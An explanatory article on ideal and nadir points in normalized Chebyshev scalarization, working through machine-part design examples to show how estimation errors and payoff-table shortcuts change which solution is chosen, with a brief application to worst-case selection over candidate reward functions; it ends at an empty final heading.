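# Ideal and nadir points in Chebyshev scalarization: how they are estimated, what errors do, and what this means for worst-case optimization over learned rewards

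## What are the ideal point, the nadir point and Chebyshev scalarization?

Multiobjective optimization deals with several objectives at once, such as designing a bridge to be cheap, light and quick to build. The objectives usually conflict, so no single solution is best on all of them. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) is one way to choose a solution. It measures how far each solution falls short of the best attainable value of each objective, and scores the solution by its largest shortfall. The solution with the lowest score is selected. Shortfalls in dollars and kilograms cannot be compared directly, so analysts usually divide each shortfall by the range of its objective. This range runs from the objective's value at the ideal point, which contains the best value of every objective, to its value at the nadir point, which contains the worst value of every objective among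 the solutions worth considering. Analysts seldom know both points exactly, and their estimates can change which solution is selected.

### Pareto optimality

The problem is to minimize k objectives, f_1, ..., f_k. Maximizing a quantity is equivalent to minimizing its negative. A solution x is feasible if it satisfies the constraints, and its objective vector is the list of values f_1(x), ..., f_k(x). The basic difficulty is that objective vectors can't always be ranked. Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, gives the example that (1, 1) is clearly less than (3, 3), but mathematics alone does not rank (1, 3) against (3, 1).

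We can rule out some solutions mathematically. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no feasible solution dominates it. Francis Edgeworth gave this definition in 1881, and the economist Vilfredo Pareto developed it further in 1896. The objective vectors of all Pareto-optimal solutions form the Pareto front.

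Weak Pareto optimality is less strict, requiring only that no feasible solution be better on every objective. A weakly Pareto-optimal solution can still be a bad choice. Suppose the objectives are minimized and the only two options have the vectors (5, 2, 3) and (5, 0, 3). The first is weakly Pareto-optimal because the second ties with it on two objectives, but nobody should choose it, because the second is better on the remaining objective.

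A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Suppose an engineer must choose among five designs for a machine part, which differ in added weight (f_1, in pounds), added cost (f_2) and added noise (f_3):

- A = (0, 4, 6)
- B = (5, 0, 3)
- C = (4, 6, 0)
- D = (9, 1, 1)
- E = (3, 3.5, 3.5)

All five designs are Pareto-optimal. A, B and C each have the lowest value of one objective, with no ties. D is the heaviest, but no other design is at least as good as D on both cost and noise. E isn't the best on any objective, but every other design is worse than E on at least one.

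### Ideal, utopian and nadir points

To find the ideal point, the analyst minimizes each objective separately over all feasible solutions and collects the results:

ideal_i = minimum of f_i(x) over all feasible x.

In the example, the ideal point is (0, 0, 0), with the zeros coming from A, B and C respectively. No design attains all three zeros. This is normal, because a feasible solution at the ideal point would be best on every objective, and there would be no conflict to resolve. The utopian point lies slightly below the ideal point on every objective. This keeps every shortfall strictly positive, which matters in a later proof. *SURFACE* (2026), a recent work on matching preferences to points of the Pareto front, gives the conventional form of the method with a reference point strictly below the minimum of each objective.

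The nadir point marks the other end of the Pareto front:

nadir_i = maximum of f_i(x) over all Pareto-optimal x.

Here it is (9, 6, 6). The 9 comes from D, the 6 for cost from C and the 6 for noise from A.

The nadir point is defined over Pareto-optimal solutions only, while the ideal point can be found by searching all feasible solutions, a larger but simpler set. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) explains that the best value of an objective is the same over both sets, but the worst value can differ because dominated solutions may be far worse than anything on the Pareto front. The nadir point also depends on which objectives the analyst includes. Adding a fourth objective leaves the first three components of the ideal point unchanged, but it can make more solutions Pareto-optimal and so make the nadir values worse.

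Suppose a sixth design F = (10, 12, 12) is feasible. All five other designs dominate it, so the nadir point remains (9, 6, 6), while the worst feasible point becomes (10, 12, 12). If an analyst used this worst feasible point to set the ranges, a dominated design would determine how much a unit of cost or noise counts. Miettinen therefore prefers the range of the Pareto-optimal set to the range of all feasible values, although the nadir point is much harder to compute than a feasible maximum or the ideal point.

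### The normalized formula

Chebyshev scalarization with normalized shortfalls selects the solution that solves

minimize over x: the maximum over i of w_i (f_i(x) − ideal_i) / (nadir_i − ideal_i).

The numerator is the shortfall, the amount by which solution x misses the best value of objective i. The denominator is the range of that objective. Their quotient, the normalized shortfall, is 0 at the ideal value and 1 at the nadir value. He, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* that this division places the whole Pareto front inside a cube with sides of length 1. They recommend considering scale because real problems, such as choosing a portfolio or designing cars for side impacts, often have objectives of very different magnitudes.

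The decision maker, whose preferences determine the final choice, can influence the result through the weight w_i. A larger weight makes a given shortfall count for more, so the selected solution tends to have a smaller shortfall on that objective. But the weight does not translate directly into a statement such as "cost is twice as important as noise". *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out that the weights rescale deviations from the ideal point and do not specify an engineer's qualitative preferences. Because the function takes the maximum, only the worst weighted shortfall determines the score, and improving a design on any other objective leaves the score unchanged.

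With all weights equal to 1, the five designs score as follows.

| Design | Objective values | Normalized shortfalls | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 4, 6) | 0, 0.667, 1 | 1 |
| B | (5, 0, 3) | 0.556, 0, 0.5 | **0.556** |
| C | (4, 6, 0) | 0.444, 1, 0 | 1 |
| D | (9, 1, 1) | 1, 0.167, 0.167 | 1 |
| E | (3, 3.5, 3.5) | 0.333, 0.583, 0.583 | 0.583 |

B is best with a score of 0.556, followed by E at 0.583. The other three each have the nadir value in at least one objective, so they score 1.

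Without the division, the result would depend on the units. E's largest raw shortfall is 3.5 and B's is 5, so E wins. If the engineer weighs the parts of the same designs in kilograms, B's 5-pound shortfall becomes about 2.3 kilograms. B's largest shortfall is then the 3 on noise, so B wins.

Exact ideal and nadir points remove this dependence. Replace f_i by g_i = a f_i + b, with a > 0, which covers any change of unit or zero. The same solutions remain Pareto-optimal, both reference values change in the same way, and

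(g_i(x) − ideal of g_i) / (nadir of g_i − ideal of g_i)
= a (f_i(x) − ideal_i) / (a (nadir_i − ideal_i)) = (f_i(x) − ideal_i) / (nadir_i − ideal_i).

The constant b cancels in the differences and a cancels in the quotient. This works only for linear changes. If the engineer scored weight by its square root, the same designs would be Pareto-optimal, but B's normalized shortfall on weight would rise from 0.556 to 0.745 and E would be chosen. The formula therefore makes the result independent of the unit, but it doesn't determine whether the fifth pound should count as much as the first.

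### Why not a weighted sum?

A simpler alternative is to minimize a weighted sum of the objectives. With positive weights, this always returns a Pareto-optimal solution. Weighted sums remain common. *Divide and Learn* (2026), which tackles large combinatorial problems, uses them for route planning and packing benchmarks. It uses Chebyshev scalarization only for a hardware and software design problem with four objectives, where non-convex trade-offs are common.

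That choice reflects the main limitation of the weighted sum. It can reach every Pareto-optimal solution if the problem is convex, which roughly means that a blend of two solutions does at least as well as the blend of their objective values. Where the front is nonconvex, there are Pareto-optimal solutions that no weights will select, which Miettinen describes as lying in a "hollow" of the front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) lists topology optimization, which decides where to put material in a structure, among the many applications that lack the necessary convexity.

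Design E lies in such a hollow. The average of A, B and C is (3, 3.33, 3), which is as good as E on weight and better on cost and noise. No actual design has these values, but the weighted sum of the average equals the average of the three weighted sums, so for any weights at least one of A, B and C scores as well as E or better. If cost or noise carries any weight, at least one of the three designs scores strictly better than E, and if only weight in pounds counts, A wins. So E can never win under a weighted sum. E does win under the normalized Chebyshev formula if we double the weight on the first objective. It then scores 0.667, while A and C score 1, B scores 1.11 and D scores 2.

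The same mechanism appears on a continuous front, a standard two-objective test case with points (t, 1 − t²) for t between 0 and 1. A weighted sum gives w t + (1 − w)(1 − t²), a parabola that opens downward, so its minimum is always at one end of the interval. The Chebyshev score is the larger of w t and (1 − w)(1 − t²). The first rises with t and the second falls, so the score is lowest where they cross, and this crossing moves along the front as w changes. *SURF* (2026), a method for spreading solutions evenly over a front, includes a numerical comparison on this front and on a quarter circle. On both, a weighted sum with evenly spaced weights produced only the two endpoints, while Chebyshev scalarization produced 16 distinct points.

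Even on a straight front, the weighted sum cannot single out an interior point. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives a two-objective example where equal weights make every point of the front tie and any other weights select an endpoint.

Miettinen gives a short proof of the general guarantee for Chebyshev scalarization. Let p be any Pareto-optimal solution and u the utopian point. With weights w_i = 1 / (f_i(p) − u_i), every weighted shortfall of p from u equals 1. A solution with a score below 1 would need a smaller shortfall than p on every objective, which is impossible because p is Pareto-optimal. So p has the lowest score. The proof needs the utopian point rather than the ideal point because p may attain the ideal value of some objective, as A does for weight, and using the ideal point in the formula for w_i would then mean dividing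 by zero. The proof does not require the problem to be convex.

Both rules belong to a family that raises each shortfall to a power p, multiplies it by its weight, sums the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the weighted sum, and with p = 2 it is a least-squares distance. As p grows, the largest shortfall dominates, and in the limit it is the only one that counts, which gives Chebyshev scalarization. In a weighted sum, subtracting the ideal values changes every solution's total by the same constant and cannot affect the choice, so only the relative units matter. Chebyshev scalarization compares the shortfalls with one another, so it depends on both the units and the zero of each objective, and an error in the ideal point can change which solution it selects.

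The maximum also makes optimization harder, because it has corners where it has no derivative and many optimization routines rely on derivatives. The usual remedy is to minimize an extra variable α subject to the condition that no weighted shortfall exceeds α. This new problem is smooth if the original objectives and constraints are smooth.

### Ties and the augmented form

Chebyshev scalarization counts only the largest shortfall, so it gives the same score to any two solutions whose largest shortfalls are equal. Suppose we add a sixth design, B′ = (5, 2, 3), to the five. B dominates B′ because it has the same weight and noise and costs less. But both have a largest normalized shortfall of 0.556, on weight, so a computer program may return either. When all the scalarization weights are positive, every minimizer is weakly Pareto-optimal, and at least one is Pareto-optimal if any minimizer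 exists. A unique minimizer is Pareto-optimal, but uniqueness is usually hard to check.

Wierzbicki reports that such ties often occur in practice, particularly in linear and discrete problems, and concludes that the plain worst-case approach "should be used with extreme care, if at all". Steuer and Choo dealt with the problem in 1983 by adding a small multiple of the sum of all shortfalls. In normalized form, with s_i(x) for the normalized shortfall on objective i, the augmented rule is

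minimize over x: the maximum over i of w_i s_i(x), plus ρ times the sum over i of s_i(x),

where ρ is a small positive number. If one solution dominates another, its maximum is no higher and its sum is strictly lower, so the dominated solution cannot win. In the example the shortfalls of B add up to 1.056 and those of B′ to 1.389. With ρ = 0.001 the scores are 0.5566 and 0.5569, and the tie is gone. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* uses this same value of ρ, with a weighted version of the sum, and keeps it small so that the maximum still dominates.

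Miettinen also describes a later alternative that first minimizes the largest weighted shortfall, then chooses the tied solution with the smallest sum of shortfalls. This needs a second optimization, but it can reach every Pareto-optimal solution, whereas the augmented form may miss some.

Wierzbicki's achievement function generalizes the idea by replacing the ideal point with a reference point, which consists of the levels the decision maker would like to reach. Wierzbicki (1979) showed in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* that this point can be attainable or unattainable. If it is attainable, the function still rewards improvements beyond it. With the augmentation term, moving the reference point can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome at which the exchange rates between objectives stay below 1 + 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.001, that limit is 1,001 normalized units gained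 on one objective for each unit lost on another, so the outcomes the augmented form misses are of little practical interest.

### Candidate rewards in place of objectives

The same formula matters for choosing a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation, when it is uncertain which reward function expresses what people want. Each candidate reward replaces an objective, with its sign reversed because designers maximize rewards. A reward's zero and unit are arbitrary, because doubling every policy's score under one candidate, or adding 10 to each score, does not change the ranking of policies under that candidate. A worst-case rule judges a policy by the candidate reward under which it does worst. This means comparing scores across candidates, so both arbitrary choices can affect the result. The normalized formula sets the zero at the best score any policy can reach under each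 candidate and uses the range as the unit, though worst-case methods for learned rewards often make other choices. Finding that best score takes work. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for training policies on several objectives, includes experiments with a smoothed Chebyshev rule. The training environment did not readily supply an ideal point, so the experimenters used an estimate that they updated during training.

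## How does an error in either point change the solution that is chosen?

The usual harm from an error in the ideal or nadir point is that Chebyshev scalarization returns a different trade-off from the one the decision maker asked for, and the output does not show this. Such an error rarely makes the method fail visibly. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* notes that a closely related method returns a weakly Pareto-optimal solution even after a "bad choice" of reference point.

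### The ray from the ideal point

On a continuous front, the score is normally lowest where the weighted shortfalls are all equal, as in the earlier two-objective test case. Call their common value t. With range_i for nadir_i − ideal_i, the solution then satisfies

f_i(x) = ideal_i + t · range_i / w_i for every objective i.

As t increases from 0, these equations trace a ray from the ideal point that advances by range_i / w_i along objective i per unit of t. The Chebyshev solution lies where this ray meets the front. With equal weights, the ray points toward the nadir point.

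Pascoletti and Serafini built a general method on this geometry. For any reference point z and any direction r, it minimizes the largest value of (f_i(x) − z_i) / r_i, as *A trust region reduced basis Pascoletti-Serafini algorithm for multi-objective PDE-constrained parameter optimization* (2022) sets out. Setting z to the ideal point and r_i to range_i / w_i gives the normalized Chebyshev formula. Neussel and Stein (2026) list this formula as a special case in *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization*, and *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization* (2025) describes the general method as shooting a ray from an origin in a chosen direction.

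The formula depends on the weight and the range only through their quotient, w_i / range_i. If an analyst estimates range_i at ρ times its true size, the result is the same as using the correct range with a weight of w_i / ρ. For example, overestimating a range by a factor of three effectively cuts that objective's weight to a third. He et al. make a similar observation about evolutionary algorithms, where rescaling the weights by the ranges has almost the same effect as normalizing the objectives.

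A nadir error therefore changes the ray's direction but not its starting point. An ideal error moves the starting point and usually changes the direction too, because the range also depends on the ideal value.

### Errors in the nadir point

The simplest continuous case is the straight front x + y = 1, where x and y are the shortfalls on two objectives as fractions of their true ranges. With equal weights and correct ranges, the solution is (0.5, 0.5). Now suppose the analyst estimates the range of the second objective at ρ times its true size. The method equalizes x and y/ρ, which gives

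y = ρ / (1 + ρ).

Overestimating an objective's nadir value makes every loss on that objective look small, so the method gives that objective too little weight. Tripling the estimated range moves y from 0.50 to 0.75, and halving it moves y to 0.33.

Among scalarizations that raise shortfalls to a power p, Chebyshev scalarization is the least sensitive to error on this front. With equal weights, the ratio y/x at the solution is ρ raised to the power p / (p − 1). For p = 2, a threefold overestimate gives a ratio of 9 and y = 0.90. As p increases, the exponent falls towards 1, its value for Chebyshev scalarization. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and at p = 1, which is the weighted sum, any error moves the solution to an endpoint of the front.

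Errors in the estimated ranges can change the chosen solution only if they change the ranges relative to one another. If the analyst overestimates every range threefold, every score falls to a third of its correct value and the ranking stays the same. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* proves that multiplying all the weights in a weighted sum by a common factor leaves the minimizers unchanged, and the same one-line argument works for a weighted maximum.

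### Errors in the ideal point

Suppose now that the nadir point is exact but the search has not found the best value of the second objective, so the analyst places its ideal value too high by a fraction δ of the true range. The estimated shortfall is y − δ and the estimated range is 1 − δ. Setting x = 1 − y equal to (y − δ) / (1 − δ) gives

y = 1 / (2 − δ).

For δ = 0.2 this is 0.56. The higher starting point alone would move y to 0.60, because the method ignores the first 0.2 of the loss. But the smaller range makes each remaining unit of loss count for more, which lowers y to 0.56.

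For small errors, y rises by about δ/4. The nadir formula gives the same rate, since ρ = 1 + ε raises y by about ε/4. The rates match because, with equal weights, the ray connects the estimated ideal point to the estimated nadir point and crosses this front halfway between them. Raising either end slightly raises the middle of the ray by half as much, and following the ray back to the front removes half of that rise.

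Ideal and nadir errors of the same size have equal effects only when the ray from the ideal point to the nadir point crosses the front halfway along. If it crosses closer to the ideal point, ideal errors have more effect. This happens on the straight front as objectives are added, because with k objectives the ray crosses the front 1/k of the way along. A nadir error of ε on one objective then moves that objective by about ε(k − 1)/k², and an ideal error of δ moves it by about δ(k − 1)²/k². With three objectives, these shifts are about 0.22ε and 0.44δ, and with ten they are about 0.09ε and 0.81δ.

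In practice, the nadir point still usually causes more trouble, because its errors tend to be much larger. He et al. report that during an evolutionary search the estimated ideal point settles near the true one very quickly, while estimating the nadir point requires information about the whole front. But the formulas show that even a small error in the ideal point can do harm when there are many objectives.

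Errors in the ideal point can also cancel, but under a stricter condition. If the weights are equal, the nadir point is exact, and every ideal value is too high by the same fraction of its range, the starting point moves along the correct ray and the solution does not change. With unequal weights, the starting point moves off the ray. He et al. warn that an ideal estimate that is close on some objectives and far off on others heavily biases the estimated range, even when the nadir point is accurate.

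Putting the shortfall in absolute value signs, as *Nadir Values* (Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, 2000) and many other papers do, adds a further risk. The signs make no difference with the true ideal point, since no shortfall is negative. But if both objectives are minimized, the front is x + y = 1, and the ideal point is estimated as (0.6, 0.6), a feasible solution with exactly these values scores 0. With absolute values, that is the best possible score, although (0.5, 0.5) dominates the solution. Without them, (0.5, 0.5) scores −0.1 and is chosen instead.

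### The shape of the front

On a curved front, the same error can move the solution by a different amount and give a better or worse trade-off between the objectives. The table shows what happens on four fronts when the second objective's range is estimated at three times its true value. Each front has a true ideal point of (0, 0) and a true nadir point of (1, 1), and the weights are equal.

| Front | Correct solution | Solution with the error | Loss on y per unit gained on x |
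|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: x + y = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.75) | 1.0 |
| Curved towards the ideal point: (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² = 1 | (0.29, 0.29) | (0.16, 0.47) | 1.2 |
| Curved away from the ideal point: x² + y² = 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.6 |
| Sharp corner at (0.1, 0.1), with straight lines to (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0.10, 0.10) | (0.08, 0.25) | 9.0 |

In every row, the error triples the slope of the ray, and so the ratio y/x at the solution. How much of that change comes from each objective depends on the slope of the front. Let m be the increase in y along the front for one unit less of x, and let r be the ratio y/x at the solution. A small relative error ε in the second range raises y by a fraction εm / (m + r) and lowers x by a fraction εr / (m + r). Where the front is steep, nearly all the relative change is in y. At the sharp corner, y rises to two and a half times its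 original value and x hardly improves. On the front that curves away from the ideal point, the solution moves much further, but y increases less for each unit of improvement in x.

Curvature determines how far from the ideal point the ray meets the front and how quickly the slope changes as the solution moves, so curvature matters more for large errors than for small ones.

Willems and Münnich (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Multivariate Optimal Sample Allocation*, show how to obtain the slope m from a single optimization. They study how many units a survey should sample from each group of a population to estimate several quantities precisely. They measure every sampling error from zero and do not divide by a range, so the ray condition simplifies to w_i / w_j = f_j / f_i. The optimization also produces a multiplier for each objective, which measures how strongly that objective constrains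 the solution. Multiplying each multiplier by its objective's weight gives a vector perpendicular to the front, and the ratio of two of its components is m.

In one of their examples, two objectives have equal values and the vector is (0.666, 0.333), so m = 2 and r = 1. By the formula above, a 1% error in the second objective's range would raise that objective by about 0.67% and lower the first by about 0.33%. An analyst can therefore check how sensitive a solution is without tracing the front. But the vector gives only the slope at one point. Their fronts are convex and lie above the tangent line, so for a large move the tangent understates how much one objective worsens as the other improves.

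Willems and Münnich also prove that, in their convex problem, the solution varies smoothly with the weights as long as the ray meets the front. A range error is a weight error, so under these conditions a small range error changes the solution only slightly. *Minimizers of Gerstewitz functionals* (2017) cites more general sensitivity results for the reference point and direction in the Pascoletti-Serafini method. These include results by Pascoletti and Serafini, Helbig and Eichfelder, and two papers by Sterna-Karwat on when solutions depend continuously or differentiably on such parameters.

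### When the ray misses the front

Once an error moves the ray past the end of the front, a larger error in the same direction has no further effect. *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) analyzes this case for two objectives with weights w and 1 − w. The rays from the utopian point to the two ends of the front define an interval of useful weights, and all weights on the same side of that interval return the same endpoint. On the straight front, with a utopian point at (−0.1, −0.1), the interval runs from 0.083 to 0.917. Starting from equal weights, the analyst would have to overestimate one objective's range elevenfold to reach an end of the front.

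With three objectives, a much smaller error can have this effect. Suppose x, y and z each lie between 0 and 1 and the front is x + y + z = 2. The correct solution with equal weights is (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). Doubling the estimated range of z moves the solution to (0.5, 0.5, 1). Since z is then at its nadir value, a hundredfold overestimate gives the same result.

Willems and Münnich point out that nobody knows in advance whether a solution with the requested proportions exists. They suggest checking afterwards whether the weighted values at the solution are all equal. If they are, the ray has met the front.

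### Jumps between separate options

With a finite list of options, the choice stays the same until an error crosses a threshold, then jumps to another option instead of moving gradually along a front. Among the five designs of the machine part, B wins with a score of 5/9 = 0.556, which comes from its weight, and E follows with 3.5/6 = 0.583, which comes from its cost and noise. If the analyst estimates the nadir value for weight at n instead of 9, B's score on weight becomes 5/n, which exceeds 0.583 once n is below 8.57. An error of less than 5% therefore changes the winner from B to E. An error in the ideal point causes the same switch once the estimated ideal value for weight falls below −0.6 instead of the correct 0.

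| Estimated nadir value for weight (true value 9) | Selected design |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | A |
| 3 to 8.57 | E |
| 8.57 to 18 | B |
| Above 18 | D |

Underestimating this nadir value by 5% changes the choice, but overestimating it does so only when the error exceeds 100%, at which point D, the heaviest design, wins. For noise, the true nadir value is 6, but any estimate above 3 still selects B. An analyst can calculate such intervals to see which component of the nadir point needs more work.

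By the common-factor rule, overestimating every nadir value can have the same effect as underestimating one. In the earlier example, the dominated design F made (10, 12, 12) the worst feasible point, while the nadir point is (9, 6, 6). An analyst who uses the worst feasible point as the nadir point doubles the ranges for cost and noise but increases the range for weight by only 11%. Dividing all three ranges by 2 gives (5, 6, 6) and leaves the ranking unchanged. E therefore wins, as it would if the analyst had underestimated the nadir value for weight by 44%.

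Neussel and Stein define a normalization that uses the worst feasible values in this way. The normalization does no harm in their work, which is about whether some set of weights can reach a given solution, because rescaling an objective changes only which weights reach it. But it does matter to a decision maker who has already fixed the weights.

An example from Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl shows how arbitrary a jump can be. They look for the best way to connect all the points of a small network without loops, where every link has three costs. The problem has eight Pareto-optimal cost vectors, with an ideal point of (4, 3, 2) and a nadir point of (11, 8, 7). A common shortcut is to estimate the nadir point from a payoff table, which lists the values of all objectives at the solutions that optimize each objective separately. Here two Pareto-optimal solutions tie for the lowest second cost,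 so the estimate is either (11, 7, 7) or (7, 7, 7), depending on which one the solver returns.

If we apply the normalized Chebyshev formula with equal weights to their data, the true nadir point selects (8, 5, 4), whose score of 0.571 is lower than the 0.6 for (6, 5, 5). A solver may estimate the nadir point as (11, 7, 7) or (7, 7, 7), depending on how it breaks a tie on one objective, and this changes which network is chosen. The first estimate also selects (8, 5, 4), but the second selects (6, 5, 5) because it raises the score of (8, 5, 4) to 1.33.

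### What a stated weight means

The method divides each stated weight w_i by range_i, so when a range is wrong, the solution matches a different set of weights, the implied weights, under the true ranges. On a continuous front, the implied weights are inversely proportional to the solution's shortfalls, measured as fractions of the true ranges. This rule comes from Miettinen's proof, and *What Weights Work for You?* (2017) also uses it to find the weights for a given solution. For the solution (0.25, 0.75) on the straight front, the implied weights are 3 to 1, although the decision maker asked for 1 to 1.

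How the decision maker chose the weights determines whether correcting the range fixes the result. Suppose an engineer says that weight, cost and noise matter equally, and expects the analyst to supply the ranges. With the true ranges, 9 pounds, 6 units of cost and 6 units of noise count as equally bad. An estimate of 18 for the nadir value of weight would instead make 18 pounds count as much as 6 units of cost or noise, and correcting it would restore what the engineer meant.

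Now suppose the engineer sees the wrong range of 18 pounds before choosing the weights, and decides that adding all 18 pounds matters twice as much as the full range of cost or noise. A weight of 2 on a range of 18 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a range of 9, so the method selects B. If the analyst later corrects the nadir value to 9 but keeps the weight of 2, the method selects E. The engineer's preferences have not changed, so the correction has made the result worse. The analyst has to ask for the weights again, or convert them so that w_i / range_i stays the same.

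Willems and Münnich consider weights hard to specify in advance and recommend adjusting them after seeing a solution and its exchange rates. The engineer would then compare B (5 pounds, 3 units of noise) with E (3 pounds, 3.5 units of cost, 3.5 units of noise). This comparison uses the original units and needs no nadir point.

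## Why is the nadir point hard to find, even in linear problems?

The ideal point can be found by optimizing each objective separately. The nadir point is harder to find because it depends on which designs are Pareto-optimal, and checking whether a design is Pareto-optimal requires considering every objective and every other feasible design. Since the 1970s, analysts have often used the payoff table as a shortcut. It gives the exact nadir point for two objectives if ties are handled carefully, but it often fails for three or more, even when every objective and constraint is linear.

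### Maximizing over the Pareto-optimal set

In a linear problem the feasible set is convex, so any weighted average of two feasible solutions is also feasible. The Pareto-optimal set usually isn't convex. Liu and Ehrgott's *Primal and Dual Algorithms for Optimisation over the Efficient Set* gives an example with two objectives, x_1 and x_2, whose front is a chain of line segments from (0, 4) to (5, 0). The midpoint of the two ends, (2.5, 2), is feasible, but the front bends towards the origin and contains solutions that dominate the midpoint.

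An optimizer can get stuck on a front with this shape. Suppose we want the largest value of x_1 + x_2 on the front. The sum is 4 at (0, 4), falls to about 2.2 along the chain and then rises to 5 at (5, 0). A search that starts at (0, 4) and accepts only improvements will stay there. Ordinary optimization routines also need the constraints as explicit inequalities, and in general we can't write the Pareto-optimal set in that form before solving the problem.

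In *Linear Optimization over Efficient Sets*, Kuno (2010) describes the Pareto-optimal set of a linear problem as the convex feasible set with the dominated solutions removed. The dominated solutions also form a convex set, because if p dominates q and r dominates s, then any blend of p and r dominates the same blend of q and s. Kuno traces the problem of optimizing over the Pareto-optimal set to Philip, who in 1972 looked for one component of the nadir point, the worst value of a single objective over that set, to show a decision maker roughly how large the set was.

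Optimizing a linear function over the Pareto-optimal set of a linear problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time would also solve a large class of difficult problems in polynomial time. Fülöp showed this in a 1993 technical report through an equivalence with bilevel programming, in which one optimization problem contains another as a constraint. Kuno noted that the report had never been published and gave a different proof.

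Kuno's proof starts from the knapsack problem of deciding whether some subset of n items has a total size of at most b and a total value of at least a given target. In the linear problem, each item j has a variable x_j between 0 and 1 for the fraction of it in the knapsack, and a variable y_j that is at least 0 and at most both x_j/2 and (1 − x_j)/2. Each item also has two objectives to maximize, x_j + y_j and −x_j + y_j. Raising y_j improves both, so every Pareto-optimal solution has y_j at its upper limit, which is zero only if x_j is 0 or 1. Kuno also shows that every feasible choice of the x_j, with the y_j at their limits, is Pareto-optimal. The smallest sum of the y_j on the Pareto-optimal set is therefore zero exactly when some selection of whole items meets the size and value conditions.

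This sum involves all the objectives, whereas a nadir value concerns only one, so we add the sum of the y_j as a further objective. It equals half the sum of the 2n original objectives. Adding it doesn't change the Pareto-optimal set, because a solution at least as good as another on all 2n objectives is also at least as good on their sum. The nadir value of the added objective is then the smallest sum of the y_j, which answers the knapsack question. So computing even one component of the nadir point is NP-hard in linear problems if the number of objectives can grow. The construction needs two objectives per item, so it doesn't show that problems with three or four objectives are hard.

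### The payoff table

Deb and Miettinen, in *A Review of Nadir Point Estimation Procedures Using Evolutionary Approaches*, trace the use of payoff tables to estimate the nadir point to 1971, when Benayoun and colleagues published STEM, an interactive method for linear problems. Each row of the table lists the objective values of the solution that is best on one objective. The lowest values in each column make up the ideal point, and the highest values make up the estimate of the nadir point. Here is the table for the five designs of the machine part:

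| Design | Weight | Cost | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (lowest weight) | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| B (lowest cost) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| C (lowest noise) | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Lowest in column (ideal point) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest in column (estimated nadir point) | **5** | 6 | 6 |
| True nadir point | **9** | 6 | 6 |

The estimate misses D = (9, 1, 1), which is Pareto-optimal but isn't the best on any single objective. This shrinks the range for weight from 9 to 5, so B's normalized shortfall on weight rises from 0.556 to 1. E = (3, 3.5, 3.5) now has the lowest score, 0.6, and is selected instead of B.

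B loses partly because the estimate came from it, and any solution with the highest value in a column gets a normalized shortfall of exactly 1 on that objective. D's shortfall on weight is 9/5 = 1.8. With correct ranges, no Pareto-optimal solution can have a shortfall above 1, so an analyst who found D would know that the estimate was too low. But D now has the worst score of the five, so Chebyshev scalarization steers the search away from it.

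The error has no upper limit. No other design matches D on both cost and noise, so D would remain Pareto-optimal even if it added 900 pounds. The true range for weight would then be 900, while the payoff table would still give 5.

### Ties and overestimation

A payoff table can also overestimate a nadir value. Suppose we add a design A′ = (0, 4, 15), which is as light and cheap as A but much noisier. A dominates A′, but both have the lowest weight, so a solver that minimizes weight alone may return either. If it returns A′, the highest noise in the table is 15 instead of 6, and the estimated nadir point is (5, 6, 15).

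E still wins, but A, the noisiest of the original five designs, moves up to second place. Its noise now counts as 6/15 = 0.4 instead of 1, so its score drops to 0.667, which comes from its cost. If the engineer had given cost a weight of 0.8, A would have won with 0.533 against E's 0.6. With the correct noise range, A would have scored 1.

The usual remedy is a lexicographic tie-break. The solver first minimizes weight, then cost among the lightest designs, then noise among those that still tie. A and A′ tie on weight and cost, and the last step picks A. A solution found this way is always Pareto-optimal, so the table can no longer overestimate the nadir point. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl also describe an alternative that takes less computation. It adds small multiples of the other objectives to the one the solver is minimizing. If the multiples are too large, the solver may accept a slightly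 heavier design that is cheaper or quieter, and the ideal value for weight will be wrong.

*A Note on the Pay-off Matrix in Multiple Objective Programming* (Kok and Spronk, 1985) shows with a three-objective problem that ties can also cause underestimation. One objective is minimized at a single corner, another at two, and the third at four. This allows eight payoff tables, which give six different estimates of the nadir point. One estimate is (32.75, 250, 45). STEM and similar methods may use such an estimate as upper limits on the objectives, which would exclude the Pareto-optimal point (30, 5, 50).

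Kok and Spronk propose trying every tie-breaking order and taking the worst value found. This requires at most 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 optimizations with three objectives, but up to nearly ten million with ten. In practice, most minimizations have a unique solution, which makes the remaining tie-breaks unnecessary. Even the full procedure would miss D, because D doesn't minimize any of the three objectives and tie-breaking only chooses among solutions that do.

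### Why two objectives are safe

With two objectives, the lexicographic payoff table always gives the exact nadir point. Suppose only weight and cost matter. Let B be the design with the lowest cost, or the lightest such design if several tie. Any design heavier than B costs at least as much, so B dominates it. So no Pareto-optimal design is heavier than B, and B's weight is the nadir value for weight. The same argument with weight and cost swapped gives the nadir value for cost.

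The proof does not require linearity or convexity. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) states the result for general two-objective problems and uses it to compute exact nadir points for a family of test problems.

If we ignore noise in the example, B dominates D, and the nadir point is (5, 4), as the rows for A and B show. If we include noise, B no longer dominates D, because D is quieter, though heavier and more expensive. The values of two objectives no longer limit the third.

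### How often payoff tables are wrong

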